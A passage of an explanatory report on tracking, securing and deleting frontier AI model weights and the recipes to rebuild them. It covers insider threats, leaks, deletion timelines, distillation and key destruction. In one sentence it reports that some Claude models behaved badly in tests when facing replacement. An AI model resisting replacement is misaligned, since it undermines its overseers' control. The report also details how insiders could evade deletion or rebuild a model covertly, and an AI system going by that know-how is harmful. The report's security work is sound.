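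Under its policy at the time, Anthropic promised that certain models would be "highly protected" against most attackers, including corporate espionage teams. The promise excluded "sophisticated insiders", defined as insiders who had lasting access to systems that process weights or could request temporary access. Habryka argued that because Claude was available in many cloud regions, its weights were in many ordinary data centres run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. With a senior executive's backing, an espionage team at one of those companies would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines. Habryka thought a competent team could then extract the weights, so Anthropic was probably breaking its promise.

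Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied the same protections in every environment, including the cloud, and had made no exceptions. Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, replied that the threat was outside the policy because the policy excluded sophisticated insiders. He also doubted that these companies have teams dedicated to stealing from partners, or that their executives would approve such a theft.

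Habryka objected that readers would take "insiders" to mean people who work at Anthropic, and estimated that counting people employed elsewhere would increase the group the policy excludes from 50–100 people to 2,000–3,000. Karnofsky thought the wider reading was natural, because people with authorised access pose similar problems whoever employs them, and pointed to an American government definition of insider threats. But Karnofsky meant only people with authorised access to the weights, and believed that most of them worked at Anthropic. On that reading, the policy would cover attacks by a technician who can touch the machine but has no permission to read the weights.

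That clarification shifts the dispute from the meaning of a word to whether such a technician could succeed. Karnofsky guessed, without being confident, that it would be quite difficult. Habryka thought that current hardware would not stop a skilled team with physical access. Amazon says its servers give its own operators no way to read customers' data, and the security firm NCC Group reviewed the design and found no gaps in that claim. The review is evidence that a lone technician would fail, but it is weaker evidence that a cloud company's leadership would, because they could change the hardware or the procedures.

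Habryka's personal guess was that there was about a 6% chance that Amazon, Google or Microsoft would consider such a theft worth the risk within a year. He compared the scandal that would follow to Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests. Still, a lab can't dismiss the possibility just because its partners are respectable, since all three companies also develop competing AI models.

An inventory needs to list the people who can reach each copy, including the partner's staff, with separate columns for permission to read the weights, administrative control of the machine, and physical access to it. It doesn't need to settle who counts as an insider. People who disagree about whether there are 100 insiders or 3,000 could then use the same list instead of relying on their impressions.

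### Leaks by approved recipients

RAND counts at least one leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time, citing press reports on Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. In both cases the developer had deliberately given the weights to outsiders and knew who was supposed to have them.

Meta announced LLaMA in February 2023 and gave the weights to researchers whose applications it approved. About a week later, someone posted them as a public download on the forum 4chan. Meta's list of approved recipients could have been accurate until then. If everyone on it had received identical files, comparing the leaked files with Meta's own would have confirmed what had leaked without identifying who leaked them.

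In January 2024 an anonymous user posted a quantized model called "miqu" on Hugging Face. According to GamesBeat, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked it, and he described it as a watermarked version of an old model. A watermark here is a hidden mark that helps to identify a file's origin. Mistral lost control of the model through a customer that had permission to hold it.

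Even an accurate list of recipients does no more after a leak than narrow the investigation to the people on it.

The list is more useful if each recipient gets a slightly different file. The invented lab could reorder the hidden units differently for each partner, which would give each partner's files different hashes without changing the model's behavior. If one set appeared online, the lab could tell which partner it came from. Each reordered set is technically a new artifact, so the inventory would need an entry for each partner. A thief who knew about the mark could erase it by reordering the units again, so this would work best against thieves who don't take the time to alter the files.

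### What happens after a delete command

When the lab deletes No. 18, the weights don't disappear at once. Google Cloud divides deletion into stages, and its document gives approximate times for each. Suppose the lab sends its request on 1 March:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| By 2 March | Google aims to have marked the data for deletion |
| Up to 31 March | A recovery period may apply, in case the request was a mistake |
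| About 1 May | Google has generally deleted the data from its live systems |
| By 28 August | Older backups that contain the data have expired |

The last date is 180 days after the request, the longest Google commits to taking. The process can finish sooner. In its main file storage service, Google also destroys the encryption keys, which can make the data unreadable before anything overwrites it. The document describes Google's general terms, and a frontier lab may have negotiated its own.

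The delay matters most if an insider wants to undo the deletion. An executive could have No. 18 deleted in front of a government witness on 1 March, receive a signed statement, and have an engineer restore the model from a backup on 20 March. The lab should record 1 March as the date of the request and keep the entry open until the provider confirms that the backups have expired. During those months, no one should be able to restore data alone.

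A delete command also applies only to its specified target. A deletion request to Google covers a particular resource, project or account, so deleting the lab's main project does not delete the storage engineer's copy in another account. If a replication rule copied No. 18 to a second cloud company, that company deletes data on its own timetable. The lab should switch off its replication rules first, or one of them may copy the model again while staff are deleting it.

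Disks need separate treatment when they break or wear out. Google tracks each storage device with barcodes from purchase to destruction. It overwrites retired drives with zeros and checks the result, and it crushes or shreds any drive it can't erase. The lab has to take the provider's word for this, since a customer can't normally find out which drives held its files.

The standard guidance on erasing storage devices comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Google's document still cites the 2014 edition, which NIST's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (2025) replaced in September. "Sanitization" means making data on a device infeasible to recover for a given level of effort, so a drive erased well enough to resell may not be erased well enough if it held weights that a foreign intelligence service wants. The new edition replaces most of the instructions for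 wiping particular kinds of device with references to other standards. It focuses on running an organisation-wide programme and on how far to trust a manufacturer's built-in erasing functions.

NIST also introduced "logical sanitization" for settings such as the cloud, where the owner of the data has no physical access to the disk. A lab with weights in many rented data centres is usually in this position.

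In the July 2025 draft of the guidelines, Chandramouli and Hibbard assume that an organisation already knows where its information is, and warn that one that doesn't will probably lose control of some of the devices holding it. The guidance is therefore meant to be applied after the inventory is complete. A lab could follow every step for the 62 copies of No. 18 in central storage, backups and caches, and still forget the disks of 12,500 serving machines.

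### What stays in memory

Stopping a model doesn't necessarily remove it from memory. When a program ends, the system marks its memory as free for other programs to use. Depending on the hardware and settings, the old contents may remain until something clears or overwrites them, or until the power goes off.

Some systems leave weights in memory on purpose. *Tangram* (2025) reports that requests for a particular model tend to come close together, so its system keeps the weights of inactive models in spare GPU memory to avoid loading them again. Host memory can serve as a similar cache, although *InstantInfer* points out that it may be too small and that wrong predictions can fill it with models nobody requests.

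A log of starts and stops would therefore miss some copies. If No. 18 stopped on a machine at noon, its weights might still be in the accelerators at one o'clock and in host memory until evening. The log should distinguish between a model that has stopped answering requests and one that has been cleared from memory. For most of a model's life the difference hardly matters, because the same machine will load it again within hours.

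When the invented lab withdraws the model or returns rented machines, it should turn off any caching for No. 18, clear the accelerator and host memory, and cut the power to the machine before recording the copy as gone. Restarting only the serving software isn't enough. Staff should also check the local disk for files the machine wrote automatically, such as crash reports, which can include parts of host memory.

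### What regulators have accepted as proof

Governments have ordered companies to delete models, though so far mostly small ones. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, settled a case against Everalbum, the maker of a photo app. The FTC alleged that the company had misled users about facial recognition and had kept the photos of people who closed their accounts. The FTC's order required Everalbum to delete the models and algorithms it had developed with users' photos and to confirm the deletion in writing.

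A 2022 settlement with the company formerly called Weight Watchers covered algorithms built on data the company had collected from children without proper consent. In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed to delete facial recognition images and any models made from them. It also had to tell third parties to delete what they had received. This notification requirement is the most useful precedent for a frontier lab because it covers copies held by other organisations, but it depends on the company knowing which organisations have them.

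The main proof of deletion in these cases was a written statement from the company. Making a false statement to the FTC has legal consequences, which gives an honest company a reason to search carefully and makes lying riskier for a dishonest manager. But the statement can't cover copies the signer doesn't know about. It was probably adequate for a photo app whose models had little value to anyone else. A government that wanted to eliminate a model capable of helping with weapons would have good reason to ask for more proof.

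For No. 18, the invented lab could also hand over its inventory's list of copies as it stood before the deletion, a record of when and how each was deleted, the settings that show when each copying rule stopped, and confirmation from every cloud company once its backups had expired. An auditor could then check 100 of the 12,500 serving machines at random. If 5% of the machines still held the weights, the chance of missing all of them would be 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. If only one machine did, the sample would miss it more than 99% of the time. Random checks are therefore a good way to detect a careless deletion that left many copies, but they would very likely miss a single copy that someone hid deliberately.

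### Reasons to keep old weights

Deleting weights also has drawbacks. In November 2025 Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of all the models it has publicly released, and of models in significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. This means a retired model could be brought back. Anthropic's reasons included that some users value particular models, that researchers can still learn from old ones, that models may have morally relevant interests, and that some Claude models had behaved badly in tests when they faced replacement.

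A lab also needs old weights to investigate incidents. If customers discover a year later that a withdrawn model gave dangerous advice, engineers can study the cause properly only by running the same version. A court or regulator may also order a company to keep evidence, and the company would then have to postpone any deletion it had promised.

The main reason to delete a model is that nobody can steal it afterwards. An old model can stay dangerous for years, particularly if it never had refusal training, and staff watch it less closely once it stops earning money. Storage cost is a weak reason to delete a finished model, which fits on one drive, but a fair reason to delete the 26 petabytes of checkpoints from a single training run.

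Much of the conflict disappears if the lab keeps an artifact without keeping every copy of it. The invented lab could preserve two encrypted copies of No. 17, offline and in different buildings, and delete the rest. If it also keeps the quantization software and its settings, it doesn't need to preserve a copy of No. 18, because it can make an identical version from No. 17. The lab could delete most checkpoints outright. Anthropic's commitment, which covers released models and those in significant internal use, would apparently allow that.

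If the lab destroys a model completely, it should still keep the hashes and a small sample of the weights. A sample like the one Bin Adil and Aamir's tool reads is far too small to run the model, but it is enough to recognise most stray copies or derivatives that turn up later.

A lab's promise to preserve a model's weights can conflict with an obligation to destroy them. If a treaty required the lab to eliminate No. 17, each of the two offline copies would be a violation, however well the lab guarded them. The lab could give them to a custodian that both sides trust, but the custodian's staff would then have access. Anthropic's commitment to preserve weights also lasts only as long as the company does. If a lab failed, its preserved weights could be among its most valuable assets, and the people who knew where every copy was might already have left.

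## Recording the means to rebuild the model

A lab with the recipe and enough chips can retrain a model it has deleted, so a promise to eliminate No. 17 is weak unless it covers the recipe. The inventory therefore also needs entries for the recipe, although part of it exists only in people's memories.

### What goes into a recipe

The table lists the parts of the invented lab's recipe and the compute needed to use it. All figures are illustrative.

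| Part | Where it is | Size | Can the lab list it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training code | Code repositories and engineers' laptops | 2 megabytes | Yes, by version |
| Training data and its order | Storage clusters | 80 terabytes | Yes, with a hash for each file |
| Settings | Configuration files | A few pages | Yes |
| Training environments and graders | Code repositories, task databases and suppliers' systems | 5 terabytes | Mostly |
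| Records of failed experiments | Logs, slides, notebooks and chat messages | Unknown | Partly |
| Staff knowledge | People's heads | None | Only by listing who worked on what |
| Compute | The lab's own data centres and rented ones | 16,000 accelerators | Yes |

The data is by far the largest part. If the lab trained on 20 trillion tokens, as Ling-1T's developers did, and stored each token as a 4-byte number, the data would take up 80 terabytes, 40 times as much as No. 17. An insider would find it much harder to carry off than the model. The order of the data takes almost no space to record, because the software shuffles the data with a random number generator. Anyone with the data, the software and the generator's starting number, called the seed, can repeat the shuffle.

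The reinforcement learning stage uses environments and graders. An environment is a setting where the model attempts a task, such as a copy of a software project with a bug in it. A grader is the program, or sometimes another model, that scores the attempt. Labs may buy some of these from suppliers, who then hold part of the recipe.

Records of failed experiments save a rebuilder from repeating them. DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, reported spending $5.6 million on compute for the final training run of its V3 model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that this excluded earlier research and experiments, and cites analysts who put the company's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. The hardware served other purposes too, so the difference between the two figures isn't the cost of the experiments, but it does suggest that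 someone who already knows what works can avoid much of the cost.

### Why know-how spreads through a lab

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* is RAND's sequel to its work on protecting weights. RAND defines "algorithmic insights" as new techniques, methods and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. The definition excludes weights, raw data and compute, so the study covers only some rows of the table, but those rows are the hardest to list.

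Twenty experts in AI research, safety, hardware and software security, half of them attending in person, contributed to a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. They judged which attacks were feasible at each of five levels of attacker skill, and which defences would work. RAND then compared the two sets of answers to find defences that were too weak or stronger than necessary. It also held follow-up interviews and searched the literature for real thefts.

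The resulting list has 44 ways to obtain a lab's insights. Most also appeared in RAND's work on weights. The six new ones include drawing an employee into conversation, learning from a former employee, and reading a screen over someone's shoulder, which shows how small an insight can be. The experts thought even amateurs could exploit some weaknesses, such as exposed passwords and careless former staff.

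RAND advised gathering weights on a few monitored systems. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues conclude that insights are hard to centralise in this way, because the same technique may exist in code, in a design document, on a slide and in several people's memories. They also found no strong link between an insight's value and how hard it is to steal. For example, the attention mechanism is central to today's language models, yet it is simple enough to leak through an overheard phone call.

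The study's five security levels therefore depend on dividing up knowledge. At level 2, staff share sensitive research only with teams that need it. Level 3 adds formal compartments, sensitivity labels on documents, and lists of who may access each compartment. At level 4, encryption separates the compartments so that no single insider can obtain the complete set. Level 5 requires isolated sites and bars anyone from working in more than one of the most sensitive compartments.

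The lists at level 3 are the closest thing to an inventory of know-how. The invented lab could give each important technique a number, record which models used it, and name everyone who has worked on it. After a leak, investigators could use these records to find out whom to interview, but not whom those people had talked to. The records also offer little protection from a chief executive, who can ask to join any compartment.

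The ratings rest on the judgment of 20 people, who disagreed about some expensive measures. Several experts from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that soundproofing and shielded rooms were worth the money, while most of those from intelligence agencies thought them essential. The finding about centralisation doesn't depend on the ratings, because researchers have to read about a training method and discuss it to improve it.

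### What Linwei Ding took from Google

The best-documented theft of this kind is the case of Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, the stolen trade secrets described Google's own AI chips, its systems of GPUs, its custom network cards, and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer. In the terms of the table, Ding took the know-how for building and running the compute, not a model's weights.

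The Justice Department's original indictment, *United States of America v. Linwei Ding* (2024), describes how, from May 2022 to May 2023, Ding copied material from internal documents into the Notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded them to a personal Google account. His job gave him access to the documents. Google logged employees' file transfers, but copying the material through the Notes app helped him avoid immediate detection.

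Google first noticed a different upload, in December 2023. According to The Wire China's account of the trial, Ding had moved 66 files to a personal account. Some contained information about Google staff, so the security team suspected he might be planning to leave and recruit colleagues. On a video call, Ding told an investigator that he wasn't looking for another job. He signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential files, and the investigator closed the case. By then Ding had uploaded more than 14,000 pages of other files.

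Three weeks later, someone told Google that Ding had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the chief executive of his own AI company. Google searched his network history and found the earlier uploads, the oldest of which had been in the logs for 19 months. Investigators reviewing camera footage saw another employee scanning Ding's badge at the office door on days when Ding was in China. The FBI searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before his one-way flight to Beijing.

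Google had the evidence in its records throughout, but nobody looked for it until an outsider gave them a reason to. Ding's signed statement also shows the risk of relying on written confirmations of deletion like those in the FTC cases. Even counting the files took a long time. The first indictment listed more than 500, while The Wire China puts the prosecutors' later total at over 1,200.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts but let the theft convictions stand (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The judge found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. According to the order, the evidence suggested at most that he came to want to make money from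 it (quoted in MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026). On 1 September the judge sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison and two years of supervised release (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

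It isn't clear that the documents helped Ding much. Prosecutors offered no evidence that he sent them to anyone or opened them after uploading them. In April 2023 an investor turned down a pitch by Ding and his partner at the time, partly because they hadn't explained the technical details well enough. The company he later founded had two full-time employees and no supercomputer. He hoped a state-owned firm in Shanghai would provide compute.

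One exchange from the trial concerns the part of the recipe that employees know, which a lab can't lock up. Ding's partner, the chairman of a Chinese start-up, asked him to brief its engineers on Google's internal library and asked whether any of it was confidential. Ding answered that the documents were confidential, but that what a person knew was not once they had left the job. A court might disagree with him about the law, but a file search would not find such knowledge.

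### An identical model, an equal one, or one that is good enough

A rebuilder could aim for weights bit-for-bit identical to No. 17's. The rebuilt model would then have the same hash as the original. An exact match matters to an auditor but would matter to few thieves.

A more practical goal is a model with different weights that does about as well on the same tasks. If the rebuilder started from new random weights, the weight-comparison tests would correctly find the new model unrelated to No. 17, although it might be just as dangerous.

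Some insiders would settle for much less. An engineer who wants help breaking into computers doesn't need a model that also writes good legal contracts. They could download Kimi K3 and apply the invented lab's post-training methods for programming and security, avoiding the cost of pre-training. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues single out post-training methods for similar reasons, noting that they are relatively cheap and could let small teams or even individuals improve public models.

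The inventory can record which parts of the recipe would most help someone starting from a public model, even though it can't list every model that would be good enough for somebody. The lab can then guard those parts of the recipe more closely. For the invented lab, they are probably its environments and graders.

### Why two training runs normally differ

If the invented lab trained No. 17 again with the same code, data and seed, it would probably get slightly different weights, because computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can change the answer. For example, if a computer that keeps only four digits adds 0.4 to 1,000, it rounds the result back to 1,000, and adding another 0.4 changes nothing. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and then 1,000.8, which it rounds to 1,001.

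Training involves an enormous number of such sums, divided among thousands of accelerators. The order of addition can depend on which part of a calculation finishes first and on how the software splits the work. The resulting differences are tiny at first, but they grow because each training step starts from the weights the last one produced. After hundreds of thousands of steps, the two runs have different weights, though the models usually get similar test scores.

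Hardware failures also make a training run harder to reproduce if it restarts on a different number of machines and splits its sums differently. Asynchronous reinforcement learning is even harder to reproduce, because the version of the model that makes each attempt depends on the timing of the last update.

Engineers can remove much of this variation by fixing the order of the arithmetic. Google's researchers did so for pre-training as early as 2022 with PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model. They could restart from any checkpoint and get exactly the same weights, because the software always did the arithmetic the same way and the step number alone determined which data came next.

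PaLM's loss spiked about 20 times during training, and each time the team restarted from a checkpoint about 100 steps earlier and skipped a few hundred batches of data. Someone with PaLM's code, data and seed but no list of the skipped batches would end up with a different model. An exact recipe therefore has to include a log of every change staff made during the run.

Reinforcement learning is harder to repeat, because the model trains on its own answers, and these have to be identical too. In September 2025 Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab sent the same question 1,000 times to a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters, on a setting that should always produce the same answer. They got 80 different answers, mainly because servers process requests in groups, and the size of the group affects the order in which the software adds numbers. When the researchers rewrote the calculations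 to keep that order the same for every group size, all 1,000 answers matched.

The fix slows models down. In a test on a smaller model, it raised the time for a batch of requests from 26 seconds to 42. Later that month the developers of SGLang, a program for running models, cut the average slowdown to about 34%. They also ran the same reinforcement learning twice on a model with 8 billion parameters and got identical training curves.

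These results suggest that exactly repeating a whole frontier run is feasible, but it would cost at least as much as the original. It would also need the same type of chip and the same software. PyTorch's developers don't promise identical results across versions or hardware, and PyTorch is a widely used training library. A lab that replaces its chips every few years may lose the ability to repeat its older runs exactly.

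### When a recipe amounts to another copy

If the invented lab can repeat its training exactly, the recipe is in effect a compressed copy of No. 17. Rebuilding the model from it takes 130 days, with 100 for pre-training and 30 for reinforcement learning. The rebuilt model has the same hash as the one the lab deleted, so an investigator who found the file could not tell from it whether somebody had rebuilt No. 17 or had kept a copy all along.

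Rebuilding the model takes less time if the lab keeps anything from partway through training. If it keeps No. 9, the base model, it has to repeat only the last 30 days. After a witnessed deletion of No. 17, an executive could truthfully say that No. 9 is a different artifact, and the lab could repeat the post-training the following month. If the lab also kept a late checkpoint from the post-training, the work might take a weekend.

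Each artifact's entry should therefore state whether the lab can regenerate it exactly, what it would have to start from, and roughly what that would cost. The recipe's entry would list the code version, data file hashes, seed, chip types, software versions and the location of the intervention log. The lab should keep the same information for a run that nobody can repeat exactly, because most of it would still help in building an equivalent model.

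Exact repetition also helps an honest lab show that its records are accurate. An auditor could pick two checkpoints saved an hour apart, have the lab repeat the training between them, and compare the hash of the result with that of the later checkpoint. A match would be good evidence that the recipe recorded for that hour is accurate, while a mismatch would mean that something was missing from the record, perhaps a skipped batch or a software update.

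A lab that has promised to eliminate a model could destroy the record of the data order and the intervention log, which would make an exact rebuild very difficult. Destroying only the seed would achieve less, because engineers often choose seeds that are easy to guess, such as 1234. None of this would do much to stop the staff from building an equally good model. To prevent that, the lab would have to destroy the data, the environments and the code, which it probably needs for its other models.

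### How quickly rebuilding gets cheaper

A recipe that only a handful of companies could afford to use this year may be within reach of many more in a few years. According to the estimate that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite, better methods halved the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If the price of compute stays the same, the cost after t months is

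cost = original cost × (1/2)^(t/8)

A run that costs $200 million, about what Gemini Ultra reportedly cost, would cost $100 million after 8 months, $50 million after 16 months and $25 million after two years. Over the same two years, the cost of the invented lab's pre-training would fall from $300 million to $37.5 million.

The estimate is quite uncertain. It comes from Ho and colleagues (2024), who gave a range of 5 to 14 months for the halving time. After two years, the $200 million run would cost about $7 million if the halving time were 5 months and about $61 million if it were 14.

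More recent work gives reason to doubt that the decline is smooth. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) tested many of the period's improvements separately and found that most had small effects. It attributed most of the gains to the switch from an older type of network to the transformer, whose advantage grows with compute. A rebuilder can't count on another change of that size within two years. The study also implies that small models have benefited much less than large ones.

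Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, estimated that it cost OpenAI about $43,000 to train GPT-2 in 2019. In January 2026, his public project nanochat trained a model that scored as well on a standard set of tests for about $73, in three hours on a single machine with eight GPUs. The cost fell by a factor of nearly 600 in seven years, halving about every nine months. Because this fall reflects cheaper and faster chips as well as better methods, the methods alone must have improved more slowly than the eight-month estimate suggests, as one might expect for a small model.

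Karpathy didn't need OpenAI's recipe because researchers had since published better ones. That will often be true of old models. An insider who keeps No. 17's recipe for two years would have to learn the newer methods to get the full saving, and by then a public model may be better than No. 17. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that compute for leading models grows about five times a year, so matching the current frontier keeps getting more expensive even as last year's models become cheaper to match.

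The inventory should therefore date each estimate of what it would cost to rebuild a model. If the lab wrote in 2026 that only a large company could afford to rebuild No. 17, it should check in 2028 whether that is still true. Models with dangerous skills that aren't available elsewhere deserve the most attention, because falling costs make them easier to recreate and nothing publicly available has replaced them.

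### Learning from a model's answers

Distillation can reproduce part of a model's ability without its weights or its recipe. The distiller sends the model many prompts, saves the answers, and trains another model to give similar ones. Labs routinely do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. It also works on a competitor's model if the distiller can get enough answers from it.

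Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese labs of distilling Claude through more than 16 million exchanges, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours.

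Besides collecting answers to copy, the labs used Claude to produce the reinforcement learning environments and graders that a thief would otherwise have to steal. DeepSeek used it as a grader by having it score other answers against a set of criteria. Anthropic also describes distillers using it to generate tens of thousands of tasks for reinforcement learning.

NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (September 2026) names six companies, adding Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three Anthropic had accused. The agencies allege that since late 2024 the six have extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. They say distillation is the core of these companies' strategy and has significantly reduced the time and money they need to train a leading model. They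 single out Kimi K3, which they say Moonshot trained with a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5.

Some of the agencies' details look unreliable. They list Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but both models came out after that, and DeepSeek had released R1 in early 2025. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and supports restrictions on selling them chips, but its counts of accounts and exchanges are still fairly strong evidence that the campaigns happened, since they come from its own records.

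The counts are much weaker evidence of how close the resulting models come to the originals. According to a White House memo from April, covered in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), distilled models can appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 competed with leading American models on several tests, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues credit partly to distillation and partly to other improvements. To separate the two, someone would have to train the same model with and without the distilled answers and compare the results. The companies could do that but have little reason to publish the comparison.

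Distillation is unlikely to replace pre-training. As a rough calculation, if each of the 16 million exchanges contained 2,000 tokens, they would total 32 billion tokens, or 0.16% of the 20 trillion in a pre-training run like Ling-1T's. That is a large amount for post-training but far too little to build a base model, so the distiller still needs one from somewhere. Anthropic also argues that large-scale distillation itself requires advanced chips.

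Training a new model on No. 17's answers is easier for an insider than for an outside company. An engineer at the invented lab might be able to send No. 17 millions of prompts without fake accounts or usage limits. The engineer could also save the probability that No. 17 gives to every possible next token, which is more useful for training the new model than the chosen words are. The engineer might not even need to prompt the model, because the lab already stores huge numbers of its answers in customer logs and reinforcement learning records.

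At about 4 bytes of text per token, 32 billion tokens take up around 130 gigabytes, a sixteenth of the size of No. 17. The inventory should list every such archive and the model that produced it. Otherwise, the lab could delete No. 17 and every known copy but still have text that could be used to train another model to imitate it.

### Whether compute or the recipe is harder to get

One view is that recipes matter much less than weights, because hardly anyone has the compute to use them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues partly agree, noting that a stolen training method is useful only to someone with enough chips, data and skilled engineers. The invented lab's storage engineer needed only two rented servers to run the stolen weights. Using the recipe would require 16,000 accelerators for over three months and a team to keep them running. Ding's experience also fits this view, since he had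 thousands of pages of designs but was still looking for someone to lend him chips.

The same study also gives reasons to take recipes seriously. A person without chips can sell a recipe to a company or government that has them. The buyer can then apply the methods to every model it trains, whereas stolen weights provide only one model, which gradually goes out of date, so a good recipe may be more valuable to a rival lab than the weights.

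The other view considers a different kind of insider, the lab's leaders. They already control the compute, the data and the staff, so they need only the recipe. They can let an auditor destroy every copy of No. 17 and then train its replacement on the lab's own machines under another name. Limits on who may own chips don't affect them, because the lab owns or rents its chips legitimately.

The leaders would still have to hide the work. Running 16,000 accelerators for 100 days takes a large team and a lot of electricity, and it leaves records that an auditor could compare with the lab's declared training runs. But hiding the work gets easier as methods improve. If the compute required halves every eight months, two years of progress would cut the requirement to 2,000 accelerators for the same 100 days. If the lab and its partners had 100,000 accelerators in total, the run would use 2% of them,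 which an executive could plausibly describe as a research project.

A lab that worries mainly about theft can reasonably spend most of its effort on weights. But destroying the weights isn't enough for a government that wants to be sure the lab itself won't rebuild a model. The government also has to know how the lab is using its chips.

The inventory can help by recording who has access to both a recipe and the computing power to run it. For each recipe, the invented lab would list the people who can read all of its parts, and separately the people who can reserve more than, say, 1,000 accelerators for a month. Perhaps 200 people are on the first list and 30 on the second. The few on both lists could rebuild No. 17 without asking anyone, and they probably include the most senior people in the company. The lab could require a second approval, from someone outside their chain of command,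 before any of them starts a run of that size.

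## Counting keys, devices and copying rights instead of copies

Up to 28,062 copies of No. 18 can exist at once, and the number changes by the minute. The invented lab can avoid counting most of them by keeping every stored copy encrypted, because an encrypted copy is useless without its key. The lab then has to account for the keys, the machines allowed to receive them, and the people who can authorise a new copy. These are fewer than the copies and change more slowly.

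### From an encrypted file to a running model

Encryption scrambles a file with a key, a secret number that can also reverse the scrambling. RAND expects labs at SL2 and above to encrypt stored weights with keys of at least 256 bits. A 256-bit key is only 32 bytes, so an insider could write it on a slip of paper. Labs can guard against this with hardware security modules (HSMs), tamper-resistant devices that use keys on request without revealing them.

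Usually, a data key encrypts the terabyte of weights, and a master key, which stays inside an HSM, encrypts the data key. The lab stores the encrypted data key beside the encrypted file. Replication rules, backups and caches can then copy both, but the copies are unusable without access to the master key.

A serving machine needs the data key, so the lab has to be sure that the machine won't misuse it. Confidential computing offers a check called attestation, in which a machine proves what software it is running. Based on the procedures in NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* and in Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), No. 18 would start like this:

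1. The lab sends the machine the encrypted weights and the approved software for running them.
2. As the machine starts, its hardware computes a hash of each piece of software it loads.
3. The processor and the accelerators sign reports about their state, using keys that trace back to the manufacturers.
4. The lab's key-release service checks the signatures and compares the hashes with a list of approved software.
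5. If everything matches, the service has an HSM unlock the data key and sends it to a protected area of the machine's memory, which the machine's owner can't read.
6. The machine decrypts the weights inside that area and sends them to the accelerators over an encrypted link.

The last step can be quick. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured about 10 gigabytes per second over the encrypted link to one GPU. Eight accelerators loading their 125-gigabyte shares simultaneously at that speed would finish in about 13 seconds.

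The key-release service also keeps a better log than the serving software. An engineer who wants to run a private copy of No. 18 has to request the key like everyone else, and restarting the copy every 50 minutes to avoid notice would add a line to the log each time.

The machine still has to decrypt the weights to use them because, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic note, computing directly on encrypted numbers is not yet practical for large models. Encryption can protect the 15,562 copies of No. 18 in storage and host memory, but the 12,500 in accelerator memory have to be readable. Their safety depends on the approved software, which under RAND's SL4 may output the model's answers but never its weights or keys. An auditor can check that one program instead of 12,500 machines, though a flaw in it would expose every machine.

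### Deleting a model by destroying its keys

If the lab destroys every master key for No. 18, nobody can unlock the data key, and all the encrypted copies become unreadable at once, including copies the lab has forgotten and copies in backups that might take 180 days to expire. An executive who tried to restore No. 18 from a backup three weeks later would recover only scrambled data. Any encrypted file the storage engineer had copied would be useless too.

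For this to work, No. 18 needs its own master keys. If it shared them with No. 17, the lab could not destroy one model without losing the other. Destroying the data key alone would be no easier than deleting the weights, because the lab has stored an encrypted version of that key beside every copy of the weights.

The lab also has to know that no spare master keys exist. RAND's SL5 includes an "irrecoverable key policy", under which a lab has no way to retrieve a lost key, so the data is lost permanently. RAND lists this as a control on access, but it would also make a promise of deletion more convincing. However, a fire or a mistake could then destroy a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars. A lab that has promised to preserve its old models, as Anthropic has, might reasonably keep backup keys, and would then need to list each one in the inventory.

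Machines already running No. 18 have the data key and would keep working after the master keys were destroyed. The lab should therefore stop releasing keys, then cut power to the machines, then destroy the master keys in front of a witness.

Destroying keys has no effect on a readable copy that someone made before the lab encrypted the model, or after a machine decrypted it. For models with dangerous capabilities, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that the owner may want to keep the weights inaccessible even to itself from the start of pre-training. The inventory should record when encryption began for each artifact and whether readable weights ever existed outside a protected machine. They probably did for most models trained so far, so destroying those models' keys would be good evidence that the encrypted copies are unusable, but it wouldn't rule out readable copies elsewhere.

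### Who may copy the weights

Under RAND's SL3, the lab also keeps its weights in a small number of centrally managed locations. It may have separate copies for training, research and production, but employees can't make more at will. Devices that hold weights or keys aren't used for less secure work or shared with other organisations.

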